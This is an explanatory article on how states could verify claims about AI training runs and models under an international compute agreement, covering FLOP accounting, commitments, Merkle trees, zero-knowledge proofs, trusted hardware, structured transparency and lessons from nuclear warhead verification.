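# Cryptographic and machine-learning techniques for verifying claims about AI training and models

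## What is a verifiable claim about an AI model?

A verifiable claim about an AI model is a statement about the model, or about the computation that produced it, that an outsider can check without trusting the party making the claim. Checking is hardest when the claim is part of an agreement between rival states. Suppose two states agree to limit the computation used to train any one model. One then reports a new model with 8 billion parameters and says its training run stayed under the limit. The other can photograph the data centre from orbit and perhaps estimate its electricity use, but it cannot observe the run. The same chips could have trained a model almost nine times as large on the same text, which would have far exceeded the limit. The first state could settle the question by handing over the model, the text and the code, but it will not, because these are what it most wants to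 keep from its rival.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ceiling on training computation for a coalition led by the United States and China. The ceiling is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

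*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the two parties the Prover and the Verifier, terms taken from computer security. The Prover makes a claim about its own model or computation, and the Verifier checks it without trusting the Prover. Verification does not have to produce certainty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses the word for anything that makes one party justifiably more confident that another is following the rules.

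Verifying claims about AI became pressing in 2026, when the United States and China agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to act quickly. As computing power grows during a pause, a party that secretly breaks the agreement can reach the capability level at which development was paused sooner, which leaves the other side less time to respond.

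### How a training run works

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and fixed rules for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training usually starts from random weights. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model in batches. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is a single number, calculated by a formula, that measures how far these predictions are from the real text.

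The software then works backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which completes one step. The model processes the next batch with the updated weights, so each step depends on all the steps before it, and the order of the data matters.

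*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that Meta trained its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, using up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 16 million tokens per batch, the size Meta lists for the main configurations, that would take about a million training steps.

Hardware fails often in a run of this size, and Meta counted 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone. The software therefore saves the state of the model at intervals, so that a crash loses only the work since the last save. Each saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. Developers keep checkpoints for recovery and debugging, but checkpoints can also serve as evidence. Someone who has one checkpoint, the batches that followed it and the code can repeat that stretch of training and check whether it leads to the next checkpoint. The full record of data order, code, settings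 and checkpoints is called the training transcript.

Pre-training, the long first stage, produces a model that can continue a text but does not yet follow instructions. Post-training comes next, and in Meta's case it took several rounds of fine-tuning, which is further training from the existing weights on smaller and more selective data. Fine-tuning can be cheap, and anyone who has the weights can do it. A claim that was true of a model in January may therefore not hold for the version in use in February, so each claim has to be tied to a specific set of weights.

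### Counting the computation

A "dense" model is one in which every weight takes part in processing every token. For each token, each weight costs about two operations on the way forward, a multiplication and an addition, and about four on the way back, when the software computes the gradient. With P parameters and D training tokens, the total C is therefore

C ≈ 6 × P × D.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about six times the ceiling in the draft agreement. Training the 8-billion-parameter model from the opening case on the same text takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the ceiling. For Meta's largest model, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports. The formula does not apply directly to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights.

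The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this formula for large dense language models and offer a second method based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, and Meta reached about 40% of peak. At those rates, 16,000 chips would take between eleven and twelve days to complete the 70-billion-parameter run and about a day and a third to complete the 8-billion-parameter run. Because the two methods draw on different evidence, a Prover that reported the larger model as the smaller one would still have to account for about ten extra days of chip use.

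Neither method is exact, and the Commission allows an error of 30% either way. The larger difficulty is deciding what counts, because a claim such as "under 10²⁴ FLOP" is neither true nor false until the parties agree on a counting rule. Under the Commission's rules, a developer who generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. Evaluations and failed experiments do not count. Nor does the training of a parent model if the new model only learned from the parent's outputs, which is called distillation. A state could therefore comply with the definition and still acquire much of a larger model's ability. Scher points out that progress in algorithms and data continues when only computation is controlled, so even a well-drafted ceiling becomes less effective over time.

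### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used standard, produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a hash that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to recover an unknown file from its hash.

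A hash can serve as a commitment, a short value that fixes data at a given time without revealing it. For example, the Prover publishes the hash of a checkpoint in March. In September the Verifier, or a machine that both sides trust, receives the checkpoint, hashes it and compares the two hashes. If they match, the Prover has not altered the checkpoint since March. If the Prover commits to a secret with few plausible values, such as a parameter count, the Verifier could hash each value until one matched. To prevent this, the Prover attaches a long random string to the secret before hashing and discloses the string only when it discloses the secret.

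Training data is too bulky to hand over whole, and the Verifier may want to see only a sample. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, makes that possible. Take a dataset of four files, A, B, C and D:

1. The Prover hashes each file.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the pair, then does the same for C and D.
3. It joins the two results and hashes them once more. This last hash, the root, is the commitment to all four files.

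If the Verifier later asks for C, the Prover sends C, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. The Verifier hashes C, combines that with the hash of D, combines the result with the joint hash of A and B, and compares the final hash with the root. This lets the Verifier check C without seeing the other three files. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so it stays short as the dataset grows. If the Prover splits 15 trillion tokens into about a million files, twenty hashes, or 640 bytes, are enough to check any one of them.

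A commitment fixes data but does not show that the data is true. A Prover can commit to an invented training record as easily as to a true one, so the Verifier relies on later tests to tell them apart. If the Prover must commit before it learns which files or steps the Verifier will pick, it cannot tailor the record to those tests.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind Verifier holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and the Prover claims that they differ in colour. The Verifier puts the balls behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A Prover who sees the colours always answers correctly, so a true claim passes (completeness). A lying Prover has to guess, and has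 about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row, so a false claim almost never passes (soundness). The Verifier never learns which ball is red. For AI, the statement might be that the Prover holds weights that match a given commitment and produce a given output on a given input. Cryptographers can in principle turn any such computation into a proof, though this takes a very large amount of computation for large models.

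A trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, relies on hardware instead: an isolated part of a chip that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. Remote attestation lets the Verifier check which program is running there. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip. When a program loads, the chip hashes it and signs the hash. The Verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the program both sides have inspected. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes how one party could supply a secret model and the other secret test questions, with both learning only the result. The industry sells this technology as confidential computing, and Nvidia's recent AI chips support it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers it good enough for commercial models but would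 not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. Both sides also have to trust the manufacturer, which is a difficulty when the leading maker of AI chips is American.

### Five kinds of claim

These techniques can verify only some claims about a model. Baker and colleagues consider only rules that can be stated as measurable properties of models, data and code. "This model is safe" does not qualify until the parties specify a test and a passing score. Most claims about a model's inner workings also cannot be verified at present. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current methods for interpreting those workings inadequate to convince another party.

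The remaining claims concern how the developer trained a model, what the finished model is, what it descends from, what it can do, and what the chips are running now. The table below lists the techniques that address each kind of claim. In the table, re-execution means repeating a declared computation to check whether it gives the declared result, and proof-of-learning is a protocol that re-executes some of the steps in a training transcript. A fingerprint is a feature of a model's weights or outputs that can identify the model or its descendants. A network tap is a passive device that copies the traffic on a data-centre cable.

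| Kind of claim | Example | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer trained it | "This run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP." | Commitments to the training transcript; proof-of-learning; zero-knowledge proofs of training; accounts of chip time from power meters or network taps |
| What the finished model is | "The model behind this commitment has 8 billion parameters." | Commitments to weights; zero-knowledge proofs about those weights; forensic analysis of weights |
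| What it descends from | "We did not build this model from yours." | Fingerprints; comparison of two sets of weights |
| What it can do | "It scores below the agreed limit on a test of weapons knowledge." | Tests inside a TEE or a jointly guarded data centre; zero-knowledge proofs of test results |
| What is running now | "These chips serve only the approved model." | Remote attestation; network taps; re-execution of sampled outputs |

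Verifying one kind of claim often requires verifying another. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer who fine-tuned it with another 10²¹ FLOP could present an accurate transcript of only that small run. The European Commission also counts the computation used to produce any weights a developer builds on, but a Verifier can apply this rule only if it can establish the model's lineage, meaning its relation to the models it came from. Similarly, a Prover could earn a good test score with a harmless model and then deploy a different one, so the Verifier needs a commitment that ties the tested weights to the weights in use.

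All five kinds of claim concern models and chips that the Verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues separately treat a different kind of claim, "We trained nothing else." Supporting it requires accounting for all the time on known chips and then searching for undeclared data centres, because a proof about a declared model cannot rule out a second model in a building the Verifier does not know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect this search to be the first part of an agreement to fail as violations require less computation, because small facilities are hard to distinguish from ordinary buildings.

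## What may the verifier learn, and what stays secret?

The Verifier can learn more from checking a declared model or data centre than the agreement entitles it to know. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security trade-off. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because effective checks would have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms. The trade-off is milder when a check reveals little beyond whether the claim is true, or when the rival's intelligence services already know whatever else it reveals.

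Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, use the term structured transparency for arrangements that settle in advance who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. With a sniffer dog, for example, the handler learns whether a bag contains explosives and nothing else about the contents.

Most ordinary checks reveal far more than the answer to the question being checked. Once someone has a copy of the information, its owner can't control how they use it. Proving one fact also often means revealing others. A driver who wants to prove her age shows a licence that also carries her name and address, because a birth date cut out of the card would prove nothing. An inspector who sees everything and reports only the answer would avoid both problems, but someone then has to watch the inspector, and two rival states may not find one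 they both trust.

### The five parts of structured transparency

Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts, which an example can illustrate. Suppose two states agree not to train models on certain dangerous pathogen research. The Verifier keeps its list of these documents secret because the list would help anyone who wanted to build a weapon. The Prover keeps its training data secret and claims that none of the listed documents was in it.

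Input privacy means that a party can process information without seeing it. Here, a program must compare the list with the training data while keeping each side's material hidden from the other. A TEE can do this if both sides trust the chip, and two cryptographic methods can do it without special hardware. In secure multiparty computation, each party splits its secret into random-looking pieces, the parties compute on the pieces, and they reassemble only the final result. This requires them to exchange a large volume of messages. Homomorphic encryption lets one party compute on data that another has encrypted, and only the key holder can read the result. The Verifier could encrypt its list and send it to the Prover to compare with the training data, but even simple calculations on encrypted data require a lot of computation.

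Output privacy means that the recipient cannot work out the inputs from the result. If the program named the matching documents, the Verifier would learn part of what the Prover holds. Answering only "none" or "some" reveals much less, but even that can be too much. If the Verifier put a single document on the list, perhaps a report it suspected the Prover's spies of stealing, it would learn whether the Prover had trained on it. The main tool for output privacy is differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers so that including or leaving out any one record barely changes the odds of any result. It works well for averages over millions of records but badly here, because noise that hides one record also hides one prohibited document.

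Input verification lets the recipient check where information came from and whether it is what the sender claims. Without it, the Prover could submit a cleaned copy of its data. Digital signatures, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs all serve this purpose. If the Prover committed to its data before training, the program can check the submitted files against that commitment. A match does not show that the model was trained on exactly those files, so the Verifier also needs a check on the training run.

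Output verification lets the recipient check that the agreed computation ran correctly. A program that skipped half the files might also return "none". A zero-knowledge proof of the comparison would rule this out, as would remote attestation of the program by a chip both sides trust. A tax auditor has to read a company's accounts to check them, but Trask and colleagues argue that combining output verification with input privacy removes that need.

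Flow governance guarantees everyone with a stake in the information that it will be used only within the agreed limits. In the example, it determines who may change the list or rerun the comparison. A safe-deposit box that opens only with two keys works this way, and multiparty computation is a digital equivalent because a new comparison cannot run unless both states take part.

Some uses need fewer than five parts. When an electricity company analyses data from household meters, Trask and colleagues leave out both kinds of verification, because nobody gains by falsifying the readings. A Prover that has broken an agreement has a strong reason to falsify its data, so a check between rivals needs both kinds.

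### What a state would hide

The weights are the most obvious secret, since anyone with a copy of them has the model. Training data may include licensed, personal or classified text. A rival could learn what to build from the architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of the model's layers, and how to train it efficiently from the developer's algorithmic methods. Harack and colleagues suggest that the code for these methods may be the most sensitive item in a declaration, because it contains many of the developer's discoveries. Customer traffic consists of users' questions and the model's answers, and some users may work for an army or an intelligence agency. Site layout includes the location of the buildings, the arrangement of the chips and the security systems that protect them.

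The Verifier also has secrets to protect, such as evaluation sets, the questions used to test a model. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), Amodo, a hardware engineering firm building a pilot verification system, argues that all such systems should use structured transparency. It lists evaluation sets, weights and data among the things to withhold.

Each kind of check puts different secrets at risk:

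| Check | What it works on | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Re-execution of training steps | Checkpoints, data and code | Weights, training data, architecture and methods, to whoever runs the check |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A statement about hidden weights or data | The statement itself, which often includes the architecture |
| Forensic analysis or comparison of weights | The finished model | Weights and architecture, to whoever runs the analysis |
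| Test inside a TEE | The model and the test questions | Scores, which show what the model does well and badly |
| Network tap | Traffic on the data centre's cables | Customer traffic and training data, or their volume and timing if encrypted |
| Power meter | Electricity use | The amount of computation and sometimes its type |
| On-site inspection | Buildings and hardware | Site layout, chip inventory and security systems |

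How much a check exposes also depends on how finely it measures. Harack and colleagues note that someone who reads a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from the chip, even in its protected mode. Averaged readings do not allow this, but they still let an outsider estimate how much computation took place.

Opinions differ on how much a human inspector would learn. Harack and colleagues think an inspector relying on unaided senses would be very unlikely to pick up anything highly sensitive in a data centre. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) are more worried that inspectors could gather details of the hardware, its vulnerabilities and the site's security. The risk would depend largely on whether the inspectors brought instruments and what else was nearby, and Harack and colleagues advise states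 to keep AI data centres away from weapons sites. The location of the chips is a harder problem, because an army that depends on them will not want a rival to know where they all are.

Many of the other leaks in the table matter less if neither side runs the check alone. A machine that both sides trust could hold the raw data and release only the agreed answers, although these would still carry information. Physicists designed similar systems, called information barriers, for inspecting nuclear warheads.

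### How permitted answers add up

Suppose the Verifier knows only that a training run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ FLOP, and the Prover agrees to answer questions of the form "Was it more than this?" The Verifier starts with 10²⁶. If the answer is no, it asks about 10²⁵, and if yes, about 10²⁷. Each answer halves the remaining range of exponents. After ten answers, a range of four powers of ten has shrunk to 4/1,024 of one power, and the ratio between its upper and lower ends is

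10^(4/1,024) ≈ 1.009.

Ten yes-or-no answers therefore fix the figure to within about 1%. If the Verifier also knows that the model is dense and has 70 billion parameters, it can use C ≈ 6 × P × D to calculate the number of training tokens almost as precisely.

This works because the Verifier can choose each question after hearing the previous answer. If the two sides instead fix ten thresholds in advance, evenly spaced on the same scale, the answers only place the run in one of eleven bands, and the top of each band is about 2.3 times the bottom. If the agreement contains a single ceiling, one question is enough. The parties should therefore settle the wording and number of questions before the Prover answers any.

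The count has to cover the whole life of the agreement. If the Verifier opens a random 1% of the files in a dataset each month, it will have seen about 11% after a year. Differential privacy makes this accounting explicit. For a chosen number ε, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε at 0.1, the factor is at most about 1.1 for one answer, but the limit rises to about 2.7 over ten answers.

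Counting questions does not protect a secret that a single question can reveal. Harack and colleagues imagine a secret test of whether a military model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern, which could reveal a weakness to exploit. They also point out that the Verifier could learn a good deal about the Prover's code from a series of tests that each check for one training algorithm. In their scheme, the Prover can inspect the test code and refuse to run it. But a Prover that sees the whole test can prepare for it, and other states may read a refusal as a sign of guilt. Harack and colleagues do not know how bargaining over such tests would end, but they raise the idea of using public tests as a reference for checking what the secret ones measure.

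An agreement can limit the instruments a verifier uses as well as the questions it may ask. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, allows member states to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the aircraft may carry only certified sensors with a resolution agreed in advance, and the host country may inspect the aircraft before the flight. A power meter built to report only daily totals would apply the same principle to a data centre.

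### Trials with real companies

The fullest trials of the framework so far have involved social media companies. Governments, technology companies and civil society groups formed the Christchurch Call to tackle extremist content online after the 2019 terrorist shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand. The OECD's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* reports that the United States, New Zealand, Twitter and Microsoft launched a pilot with software from OpenMined, a non-profit whose members included several of the researchers behind the 2020 framework.

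*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 project in which outside researchers studied the recommendation algorithm of Dailymotion, a French video platform, without seeing the platform's data. Dailymotion put data on its videos, including how strongly the algorithm recommended each one, on a secure server, and gave the researchers invented data for developing their code. The researchers proposed to measure whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, then submitted their code with an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed both and let the code run on the real data. The researchers learned that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. LinkedIn also took part in the project. Outside researchers there could query about 70 million rows of data, according to OpenDP, whose software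 added differential privacy to the results.

These trials protected the companies' secrets, but the researchers largely had to trust the companies to be honest. Beers and Toner say that protection against an owner who deletes records or swaps the audited model for another could be added in the future. A rival state would need that protection from the start. In a later trial with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, OpenMined used a secure enclave that certified which code had run, but the model and the test questions were already public, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

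### Can the tools protect a bad arrangement?

*OpenMined*, a profile of the pilot on the British government's website, includes the claim that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. Even if that were true, good privacy tools could still make the answer to a poor question look authoritative. A flawless proof that a run stayed under 10²⁴ FLOP would not make a rival safer if the counting rule had a loophole for distillation.

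Trask and colleagues accept the general point, writing that a company could analyse its users' behaviour with flawless encryption and differential privacy and still use the results to manipulate them. They reply that the framework provides means and leaves others to choose the ends, so people must always ask for whom an information flow is ideal. This is a fair defence of the tools, but negotiators still have the harder task of choosing questions whose answers matter.

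Privacy measures can also hide what an auditor is looking for. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* warns that anonymised or reduced data can mask disparities in how an algorithm treats people. Structured transparency partly solves this problem, because the auditor's program can run on the full data. But an auditor who cannot look at the data may not know what to ask, and in OpenMined's deployments up to early 2025 the owner could refuse any question. Beers and Toner want laws requiring owners to accept important research. No legislature can impose such a law on two rival states, so their agreement would have to specify which questions the Prover may not refuse.

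## What does nuclear warhead verification teach?

Nuclear arms control also has a conflict between proof and secrecy, and physicists have worked on it for decades. Suppose a state promises to dismantle a nuclear warhead and presents a sealed container said to hold it. The inspector must confirm that the container holds a warhead, because the state could otherwise dismantle a dummy and keep the weapon. Looking inside would settle the matter but reveal the design. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rules this out because it bars nuclear-armed states from helping others to acquire the bomb. In this field, the Prover is called the host and the Verifier is called the inspector.

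Treaties between Washington and Moscow have mostly avoided the problem of verifying warheads directly. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains that the treaties limit deployed strategic weapons, so inspectors can count the silos, submarines and bombers that carry them. Warheads in storage are not on a carrier, so a treaty that covered them would need a check on the warhead itself. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* concludes that inspectors cannot be certain without opening the weapon, so any agreement has to tolerate some doubt.

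### Attributes and templates

An attribute check tests whether an object has a few non-secret properties that the two sides have agreed on, such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium. A template check compares the object with one that the inspector already accepts as a genuine warhead.

Attribute checks are easier to negotiate than template checks but easier to cheat. If the agreed minimum were 2 kilograms of plutonium and the warhead contained 4, the host could remove almost half and still pass. Glaser and colleagues point out that once the thresholds are fixed, the host knows exactly which diversions will go unnoticed. A template check could detect the missing plutonium and tell one type of warhead from another. But it requires a reference warhead that the inspector trusts and a way to compare the two objects without revealing secret information about either.

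### Information barriers and the double trust problem

Both kinds of check involve sensitive measurements. Plutonium gives off gamma rays whose energies reveal its mix of isotopes, and a host may regard the exact mix as secret. An information barrier takes the full measurement inside a closed instrument, compares it with the agreed criteria and displays only "pass" or "fail".

Each side then has a reason to distrust the instrument. The host must be sure that it does not store or transmit the measurement. The inspector must be sure that the light reflects a real measurement, even though the host usually keeps the instrument between visits and could tamper with it. Glaser and colleagues call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. The two checks conflict because an inspector who takes the instrument apart after a measurement may find the secret data inside.

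The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the parties first looked for an instrument that could not pick up secrets, and found none. They settled on checking three attributes behind an information barrier: plutonium was present, it contained at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, and its mass exceeded a minimum set for each facility. They did not try to show that the plutonium came from a warhead, because that would have required trusted templates and exposed more secrets. To decide how many containers to sample, they assumed that a diversion of about 1% of the monitored stock could matter strategically.

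The working group reported in 2002 that no technical problem stood in the way of IAEA inspections. That was generous, since Shea himself later listed the authentication of instruments among the unresolved issues, in a talk described in *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* from VCDNP, a Vienna research centre. But the project ended for political reasons. Although the two countries had nearly agreed on a model verification agreement by November 2001, the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in it than their predecessors and closed the initiative in 2002.

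Britain and Norway tried to solve the trust problem by designing an instrument together. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes two prototypes, one from each country, based on a common design. A detector recorded gamma rays, and software checked whether their energies matched the declared material. The instrument showed a green light if the material was present or a red light if there was none or too little, then deleted the data. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, and British inspectors followed the parts from room to room. Both prototypes worked, but the host supplied all the equipment and the exercise left out authentication.

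A later version measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the team wrote the software twice to see which version would be easier to authenticate. One version was in a high-level programming language and the other was in assembly code, which is closer to the instructions a processor runs. In 2015 the two governments still described the instrument as a research tool. They had not settled how to interpret its results on an unknown object outside the laboratory, or how to establish that an item entering the system was a warhead.

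Their exercises also showed that inspectors need more than a good instrument. In 2010, Britain, as host, gave the Norwegian inspectors no building plans or details of the container's construction, so they could not judge whether the seals were secure or whether the host could fool the detector. A similar American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 led to friction between the two sides. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* attributes this to different expectations, as the monitoring side had not expected to justify its authentication tasks to the host.

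### A check that never records the secret

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Nature*, 2014) proposes a template check that avoids the need to hide a secret measurement. The check relies on a warhead that the inspector already knows to be real, called a "golden warhead" in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013).

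A source fires neutrons at the warhead, and detectors on the far side count those that pass through. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts form a picture of the inside, much like an X-ray. To hide the picture, the host secretly exposes the detectors to neutrons beforehand. This preload gives each detector as many counts as the genuine warhead will block.

Suppose each detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way:

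| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutrons that pass through the genuine warhead | 300 | 600 | 450 |
| Preload | 700 | 400 | 550 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Neutrons that pass through a dummy | 450 | 600 | 450 |
| Total for the dummy | 1,150 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A genuine warhead gives a flat result, from which the inspector learns nothing about its design. Real counts vary at random by about √1,000 ≈ 32 either way, so the dummy's excess of 150 would stand out. This random variation does not reveal the design either. The preload and the later measurement each contribute some of it, but for a genuine warhead the total is always the spread expected for a count of 1,000, so the inspector could have generated equally informative numbers without measuring the warhead.

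A dishonest host could still preload the detectors to suit the dummy, with 550, 400 and 550. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the golden warhead and which on the item under test. If the two objects are identical, the choice makes no difference. If one is a dummy with its own preload, there is a 50% chance that each object gets the set meant for the other. The first detector would then show 850 for the golden warhead and 1,150 for the dummy. With fresh preloads each time, a cheating host has a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) of passing five rounds.

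More items make cheating harder in a single round. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, consider ten objects, one of them the reference. If the host substitutes nine dummies and prepares nine matching preloads, the random assignment pairs everything correctly one time in ten. If a wrong pairing also escapes notice 10% of the time, the host's chance of success is

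0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

The detectors also ease the double trust problem because they need no electronics. They hold tiny drops of liquid that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike. After a successful test, the detectors no longer hold a secret, so the inspector can count the bubbles and check that the detectors work. This protects only an honest host's secrets. If a dummy fails the test, the uneven counts reveal something about the objects or the preload, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

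An honest host could also lose secrets by accident. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) records the views of a panel at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. If the neutron source failed to run, the detectors would show the bare preload. In the example above, an inspector who saw 700 could subtract it from 1,000 and recover the secret count of 300. A slightly misplaced warhead would leave traces of its edges, and these could build up over many inspections. The inspector would also want proof that the system rejects fakes, but a rejection would leak secret information. The panel suggested discarding the detectors' positions before counting, though it was unsure whether the remaining numbers would be harmless.

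The panel's more basic objection is that the protocol needs a golden warhead, a reference the inspector trusts to be real. Without one, every container could be empty and they would all pass because they matched. An inspector could choose the reference from a missile on active duty, assuming that a state would not deploy duds, and then guard it continuously. The protocol proves only that two objects match, so its value depends on how much the inspector can trust the reference.

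### Results with physical objects

Philippe and colleagues tested the method with two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a metal hood, using seven detectors and a target of about 1,200 bubbles in each. An arrangement identical to the reference gave a flat result within the expected noise. The system clearly detected three altered arrangements: one with left and right swapped, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. A fourth, with aluminium in place of one steel cube, was borderline. A matching arrangement would produce a deviation that large about 1.3% of the time, so the result would be weak grounds for accusing a state of cheating. Counting more bubbles would make the test more sensitive. The experiment demonstrated the principle, but it used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it did not show that the method could catch a carefully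 made fake warhead.

Another approach relies on each isotope absorbing neutrons most strongly at particular energies. The host places the object in a neutron beam with a filter of secret composition, and the inspector compares the combined signal with the one from the reference and the same filter. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports a successful experiment in 2019. The inspector does learn an upper limit on the amount of material in the warhead, because the warhead cannot contain more than it and the filter contain together. According to the paper's calculations, a filter with one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would raise this limit far enough to make it useless.

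### Where the analogy with AI holds and where it fails

The double trust problem applies almost unchanged to any machine that examines secret weights, and to the chips inside it. The inspector's late choice also carries over to AI, where it means choosing which training steps to check after the Prover has committed to them all. Marleau and colleagues consider this late choice one of the most valuable parts of the protocol because it works with any measuring technique.

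The most damaging difference is that model weights, unlike warheads, can be copied. A warhead is in one place at a time, so an inspector can seal it, follow it to the workshop where it is dismantled, and confirm that the total has fallen by one. Anyone who holds a model's weights can easily copy or alter them. Deleting one copy doesn't show that the others are gone, and a seal that protects a machine can't ensure that a file on it is the only copy. Leaks are also more serious for models, because a state that obtained the weights could run the model on chips it already has, whereas a state that obtained a warhead design would still need plutonium and a factory.

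AI has no golden model either. Developers design each model to differ from the last, so resemblance to an approved model would not show that a new one complied with a limit. Templates can support narrower claims, such as that the model in use is the one the Verifier tested. A limit on training computation has to be checked as an attribute, and the distillation loophole is an example of a weakness that attribute checks on warheads share.

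A model also gives off nothing like plutonium's gamma rays, and a data centre's power use shows little about the purpose of its computation. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computation from outside, and they base their proposals on chips, the input that is easiest to control physically. Plutonium is therefore a better analogy for chips than for models. Even so, an article in War on the Rocks (2026), an American security magazine, notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes at once. Its compliance records could reveal a laboratory's pace of work, and better analysis might later extract more from the same stored data.

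Other differences make AI easier to verify. A hash fixes every bit of a model, while genuine warheads differ slightly and every measurement of them is noisy, so a nuclear check needs a margin of error that a cheat can exploit. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes cryptographic protection for the data that states exchange about their warheads. That can secure a declaration, but someone must still connect it to a physical object, whereas a committed model file is itself the object. A Verifier with access to the transcript can also repeat part of a training run, provided the hardware gives repeatable results, but nobody can remake a warhead to check that it comes out the same. A simple cryptographic exchange takes seconds, while Marleau and colleagues expect a single warhead measurement to take tens of minutes to hours.

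Opinions differ on how to weigh these points. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems for AI would be no greater than those nuclear arms control has managed. Uppsala University (2026) considers past inspection regimes insufficient for AI and recommends continuous monitoring, with site visits to investigate anomalies. These views are closer than they sound, because the first depends on work still to be done, including secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing its owner's secrets.

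### From laboratory to treaty

The nuclear tools developed slowly. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, from 2016, dates the basic paradox back more than five decades. The Trilateral Initiative began eleven years before the British and Norwegian project, which took another five years to reach tests on plutonium. The zero-knowledge method went from a conference paper in 2012 to tests on metal cubes in 2016. In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* still found no fully worked-out protocol that could both authenticate a warhead and protect its secrets.

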